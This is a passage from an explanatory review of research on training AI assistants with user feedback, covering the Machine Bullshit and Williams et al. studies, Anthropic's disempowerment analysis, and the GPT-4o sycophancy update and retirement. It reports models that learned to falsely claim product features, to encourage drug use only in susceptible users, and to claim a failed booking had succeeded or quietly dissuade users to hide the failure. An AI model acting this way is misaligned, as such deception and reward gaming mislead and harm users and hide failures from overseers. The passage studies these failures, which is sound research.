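A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how the answers had changed. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 68% of the time afterwards. When the table did not specify the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. Correct claims about features that were present also rose, from 88% to 98%, so the model was coming closer to saying yes regardless of what was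 in the table. Its claims to customers had become less closely tied to the information it had, and its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that this was not simply because it had become confused about the products.

The follow-up also compared how much four misleading styles harmed customers. After training, the most harmful style was making true but misleading statements, such as praising a product's strengths while leaving out a serious drawback. It was associated with a drop in utility of 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training. Claims made without evidence were associated with a drop of 0.53 after training. Customers may find true but misleading statements hard to catch because every sentence can be accurate.

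### Judging after the outcome

Both kinds of feedback can be written as an estimate of how good a choice will be:

value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here, s is a possible outcome, U(s) is how good it would be for the customer, p(s) is its probability, and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes. The foresight value takes p from what the customer believes after the conversation, while the hindsight value takes it from the real outcome or from a simulation that does not depend on what the assistant told her.

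Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a shopper and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the assistant has made her 95% sure that the television she chose is suitable, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If the true chance is 30%, the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making a false claim, but it can raise the hindsight value only by getting her to choose something better.

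Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation does not have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. A weak simulator still helped. Average utility was 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator. But the argument does not cover every error. If a simulator wrongly predicts that cheap televisions always work well, an assistant can still earn approval by steering people towards them.

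Hindsight feedback also depends on how much the evaluator learns. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950, but the model trained on hindsight feedback described the $950 one as the only one that did. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. Its racks were adjustable, so limited hindsight would not have revealed the error, and she would have needed to learn about the $770 dishwasher as well.

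The researchers then tested the trained models with 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios with assigned requirements. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and the researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product.

| Result | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback |
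|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who asked people for their opinion at the end of the conversation, as most developers do, would have had no reason to prefer the second model. For the model trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the utility they got.

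This part of the study tested real people, which makes it more convincing than the simulations, but the test was small. Ten scenarios cannot represent shopping in general. Participants also chose from ready-made questions, read answers that the models had written in advance, and did not have to live with the products they chose.

### Users who reward bad advice

Average utility can hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, simulated users talked about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The training data described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

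The model learned to encourage the susceptible 2% of users and to give everyone else ordinary advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible, so other cues were enough. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful answers.

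In the Pell Grant example, training hurt a minority because the reward model couldn't identify them, whereas here it hurt a minority because the assistant could. More information about users therefore does not solve the problem when training rewards immediate approval. It may let the assistant find the people whose approval is easiest to win with bad advice.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety data, but this did little in this setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. After training on their ratings, the model told them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the model began questioning,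 for example, whether the weather was good enough for the trip, and users who were talked out of going never found out that the tool was broken.

### Simulated judges and clear requirements

An obvious objection to most of this research is that language models supplied the feedback. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer by asking 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios. The simulation picked the same store as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its purchase decisions matched people's. That is reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample. If the simulation agreed with the majority only 75% of the time, it would still match all ten about 6% of the time. Matching the majority also doesn't show how well the simulation represents people who disagreed with the majority.

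Williams and colleagues did no experiments with real users, which would have been costly and possibly unethical. They concede that their simulated ratings do not represent most users, but point out that the result requires only a small minority to rate answers this way. The simulations make the danger plausible without showing how common it is. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the danger also exists outside simulations.

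The shopping tasks are also unusually simple, because each has one clear requirement and the researchers know which products meet it. Maria's question about quitting has no single requirement against which to check the advice. She may care about rent, her health, her pride and her career, and she may not know how to weigh them. Anyone scoring the advice would have to weigh them for her, which reopens the dispute over who decides what is good for people. The experiments therefore show that training can raise approval while lowering benefit when the benefit is easy to define. I see no reason for the gap between approval and benefit to close when benefit is harder to see, but its size in such cases is unknown.

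Finally, hindsight can mislead, because people who know how something turned out often overestimate how predictable it was. If Maria follows careful advice and her new employer goes bankrupt, she may blame the advice because the bankruptcy now seems predictable. She may also defend answer A after quitting, because admitting that it was bad advice would mean admitting her own mistake. The shoppers had little reason to do this, since they had no money or pride at stake.

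Luck causes a more serious problem when the evaluator sees only one outcome for each answer. Suppose risky advice about Maria's savings gains her 1 unit 95% of the time and costs her 100 units the other 5%, while cautious advice always leaves her where she started. The risky advice loses 4.05 units on average, but an evaluator who compared one outcome of each would prefer the risky advice 95% of the time. Hindsight comparisons are still ordinal, so they can favour small, frequent gains over protection against a rare disaster. Showing evaluators many possible outcomes at once, or recording how bad each one was, would help.

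### Needs that show up later

Hindsight is most useful when going without something has consequences that a person soon notices and can trace to the advice. Maria's rent is a good example. If she quits with three weeks of savings, she will know within about a month that the question in answer B was the right one. If asked for feedback then, she would favour B, even if she had loved reading A. With hindsight, people would also discover false claims about a medicine's price, a visa deadline or whether a job offer was final.

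Needs that take years to show are harder to capture with hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues prove that, in their model, such feedback approaches the ideal as evaluators see further ahead. How far ahead they must see depends on how much later consequences matter. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, the first three months carry only 27% of the total weight and the first two years 92%. A rating after three months could therefore miss most of what matters about a career, an illness or a friendship.

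Some needs stay hidden however long the evaluator waits. A woman with undiagnosed diabetes might follow an assistant's advice to sleep more, feel tired for another year and never connect that to the advice. People also do not see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no new information, even if the assistant had talked them out of a product that suited them. If cautious advice keeps Maria in a job with a manager who bullies her, she will never know whether she would have had a better year elsewhere. In hindsight, she may also overlook her sister, who is also hurt if an assistant encourages a quarrel.

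A simulation could include the diagnosis, the other job and the sister. But the developer would have to think of them beforehand, and the person judging the simulated year would still have to decide how much each one matters.

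## Ratings and choices in deployed assistants

In most of the training experiments, language models played the users, so no real person's job or friendships were at stake. The companies behind Claude and ChatGPT record how people rate answers that can affect their actual lives. These records cover far more people than any trial, but the users were not randomly assigned to different answers.

### Conversations that could mislead people

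In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team wanted to know how often an assistant might disempower someone. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

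The definition covers several ways an assistant could lead Maria into a decision she would regret. It does not cover need, since she could understand her finances perfectly, act on her own values and still be unable to pay the rent.

A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential means that the assistant could give the user false beliefs, for instance by assuring Maria that her manager is plotting against her.
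- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the assistant. Maria might ask whether she is a coward for staying and accept the verdict.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions that depend on her values. The assistant might write Maria's resignation letter, and she might send it unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each kind from "none" to "severe". The most common severe grade was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations. At least one kind reached a moderate grade in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts. More often it affirmed what the user already believed, often about what someone else was thinking or feeling.

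Harm was visible in a few conversations. Some users reported sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it immediately. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of people adopting false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

The grades are rough. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and the main results depend on distinguishing "mild" from "moderate".

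### Thumbs up for misleading conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied approval using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group of conversations with the share among all rated conversations.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgments or actions | Above average for all three kinds |
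| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values | Well below average |

The second row is the most worrying, because someone whom an assistant has persuaded of a conspiracy has no reason to complain and may be grateful. The third row is less informative than it looks. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret following advice will rate it badly. The low ratings fit the finding that hindsight changes people's judgments, but they come only from people who noticed that something had gone wrong.

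The data include only users who chose to give a rating, and this alone could produce a gap. Suppose people like 60% of all conversations, whatever the subject. If those who like a personal conversation are twice as likely to rate it as those who dislike it, 75% of the ratings for personal conversations will be positive. The researchers found the same pattern within every subject area, so the gap doesn't arise simply because people rate personal advice more generously than code. It could still arise if people who seek reassurance are more inclined to click thumbs-up.

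Each rating also covers a whole conversation. If Claude helps Maria draw up a good budget and then falsely assures her that she will find work within a week, she can give only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for both. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker answers. The randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point, because people were assigned to models at random and those assigned a sycophantic model gave higher ratings.

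Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common in the rated data during 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Claude's behaviour may have got worse, or users may have come to trust it with more. The increase may also be a side effect of better models. If they make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down over broken code, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated data.

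Sharma and colleagues concede that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. Deferring isn't always a mistake. A patient does it when she follows her doctor's advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports a similar division among users in posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation and said it helped. A developer can't tell from an average rating across all these users whom the affirmation helped.

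### A reward model that did not object

Developers rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 32 answers to each conversation and Claude Opus 4.5 to judge which were disempowering.

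The researchers used the reward model to select the best of N answers and raised N from 1 to 32. As N increases, the reward model's scores have more influence on which answer is selected. The outcomes below assume that 60% of the answers are disempowering and that the reward model selects the best of eight.

| Reward model | Chance that the chosen answer is disempowering |
|---|---|
| Always avoids disempowering answers | 0.6⁸, or 1.7% |
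| Doesn't care | 60% |
| Always prefers them | 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9% |

The real reward model behaved much like the one in the middle row. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This is better than the thumbs data would predict, and suggests that the other things Anthropic trains for partly offset the effect of rewarding approval. But if the assistant already tends to tell Maria what to do, training with this reward model would not correct that.

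The conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary use. Inconsistent judging could also have hidden a modest effect. And picking the best of 32 answers is weaker selection than a full training run, which can amplify small preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows what can happen when approval has more influence. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

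The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can be informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

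Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no specific test. OpenAI launched the new version because of the good test results and user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

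GPT‑4o's sycophancy was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

User feedback also helped to expose the mistake, even though test users' ratings had favoured the launch. OpenAI watched this feedback, among other signals, over the weekend. Users can describe what is wrong with an assistant in a complaint, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. The wider release also reached many more people and gave them a few days to notice a pattern that might seem like ordinary friendliness in a single answer.

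The episode is strong evidence that users can give an assistant good ratings even when it behaves in ways its company is unwilling to defend. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures from its tests. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but it would still not reflect harms users never notice.

### The removal of GPT-4o

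OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available by default on all paid plans, the cheapest listed being Plus at $20 a month. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice and a second wave of protest.

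*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical uses. One user had named the model Rui and said that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Other users objected mainly to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to mention rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

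*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the whole dispute, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two reasons.

These posts show what committed protesters said, but not how common such feelings were. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of ten posts each. People also write such posts to persuade a company, which encourages strong language.

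OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o with a different measure, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not say which users it counted. If it counted everyone, including people on the free plan who could no longer select the model, the share among those who could select it was higher. For example, if one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

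Other features of the service also reduced the number. People had to select GPT-4o from a menu, while a newer model was the default. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. The people most attached to GPT-4o might therefore lose it in the conversations they cared about most. Low use is good evidence that most people did not mind switching to a newer model, but it provides little evidence of how much the others lost.

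Paying for a subscription doesn't show how much a user values a particular model either. Suppose Maria thinks the Plus plan is worth $25 a month with or without GPT-4o, while a colleague thinks it is worth $25 with the model and $5 without. Both pay $20 a month while GPT-4o is available, but only the colleague cancels when it is removed, so the company would learn more from cancellations than from subscriptions. Neither figure would include someone on the free plan who depended on GPT-4o but could not afford $20.

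The deeper dispute is whether attachment to GPT-4o benefited users at all. One user in Lai's sample credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in successive GPT models, suggests that theories of attachment explain the protests better than any rational assessment of lost capability. Wu argues that, through long use, users had built up something valuable that a technically better model might not replace. These views are partly compatible, because people can grieve the loss of something that was good for them.

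In remarks quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman worried about a different group, users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly" nudged away from their longer-term well-being. He also told Platformer that few people had intense relationships with a particular model. Neither remark shows whether those few were better or worse off, and neither does distress at losing the model, since people can want something badly without benefiting from it.

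Kirk's trial of warmer models can't settle this, because its participants had no long history with the model they used. A better test would have been to follow GPT-4o's regular users for some months before and after OpenAI removed the model, ideally with users losing access in random order. Researchers could have seen whether those who lost it first slept worse and withdrew from other people, or recovered after a bad week and called their friends more often.

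OpenAI says that the protests shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is. This setting provides information that a thumbs-up doesn't, because a person chooses it in advance and keeps it across many conversations. If Maria turns the warmth down on a calm day but gives flattering replies a thumbs-up on a bad one, the company at least has a record of both.

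### Votes between anonymous models

Visitors to public comparison sites such as Arena don't know which model wrote which answer, so loyalty to GPT-4o can hardly affect their votes. An answer's appearance still can, because a long answer with headings and lists may look thorough to voters who haven't checked its content.

A site can adjust for this by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

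log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Here γ measures how much extra length helps an answer win. The site can estimate γ because it compares the same two models many times, and which one writes the longer answer varies. Headings, lists and bold type each have their own term.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's answers are usually one unit longer. If γ is 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.11, and A would win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length. If γ is 0.5, B would win slightly more than half. When Arena adjusted its ratings this way in 2024, length mattered far more than formatting. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, and several larger models rose.

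The adjusted ranking isn't always fairer. Answer B to Maria's question might be longer because it asks about her savings, and adjusting for length would then remove some of the credit it deserves. Controlling for length and formatting also doesn't correct for flattery, which is harder for a program to count than headings. Someone would first have to judge which answers flatter, and voters often don't notice.

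A vote is also weak evidence of what a person will later use or buy. The voter sees a single exchange and may never use the winning model again. In the PRISM follow-up, people's bids for a subscription usually matched their ratings, but the bids were hypothetical. Real use also depends on price, habit and defaults, as the small number of people who went back to GPT-4o suggests. To find out whether votes predict spending, a site would have to offer its voters real subscriptions and see which they kept.

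### Written rules about users' interests

Developers also write down how they want their assistants to treat people. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants at the moment, and to avoid encouraging kinds of reliance that she would not endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistant to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them.

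Like Harsanyi's idea of true preferences, the constitution's test is hard to apply, because Claude has to guess what Maria would endorse. The rule against flattery is easier to check but covers less, since an assistant could follow it without ever asking Maria about her rent.

Both companies also want to respect users' decisions, which can conflict with looking after them. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, Altman said that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back, so that they get "what they really want". Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant risks disempowering a user if it replaces her values with its own, even with good intentions. Asking Maria how long her savings would last is consistent with both views, but refusing to help with her resignation letter until she has saved three months' rent would not fit either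 very well.

Developers use rules to generate training examples, reward answers that comply, and test new models before release. Before the April update, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and agreement with the Model Spec was already one of the things OpenAI rewarded. But no launch test covered sycophancy, so the company released a sycophantic model. It concluded that stated goals "need to be backed by strong evals" (tests) and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches.

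OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, which is some evidence of improvement, though it comes from the company itself. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a written rule caused the reduction. A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the rules about users' interests, and compare the answers. The 360 conversations from Sharma and colleagues would be a reasonable place to start.

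Even that experiment would need a reliable way to recognise answers that serve the user. In the reward-model test, Claude sometimes judged two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on such judgements could learn to add the phrase while still telling Maria to quit.
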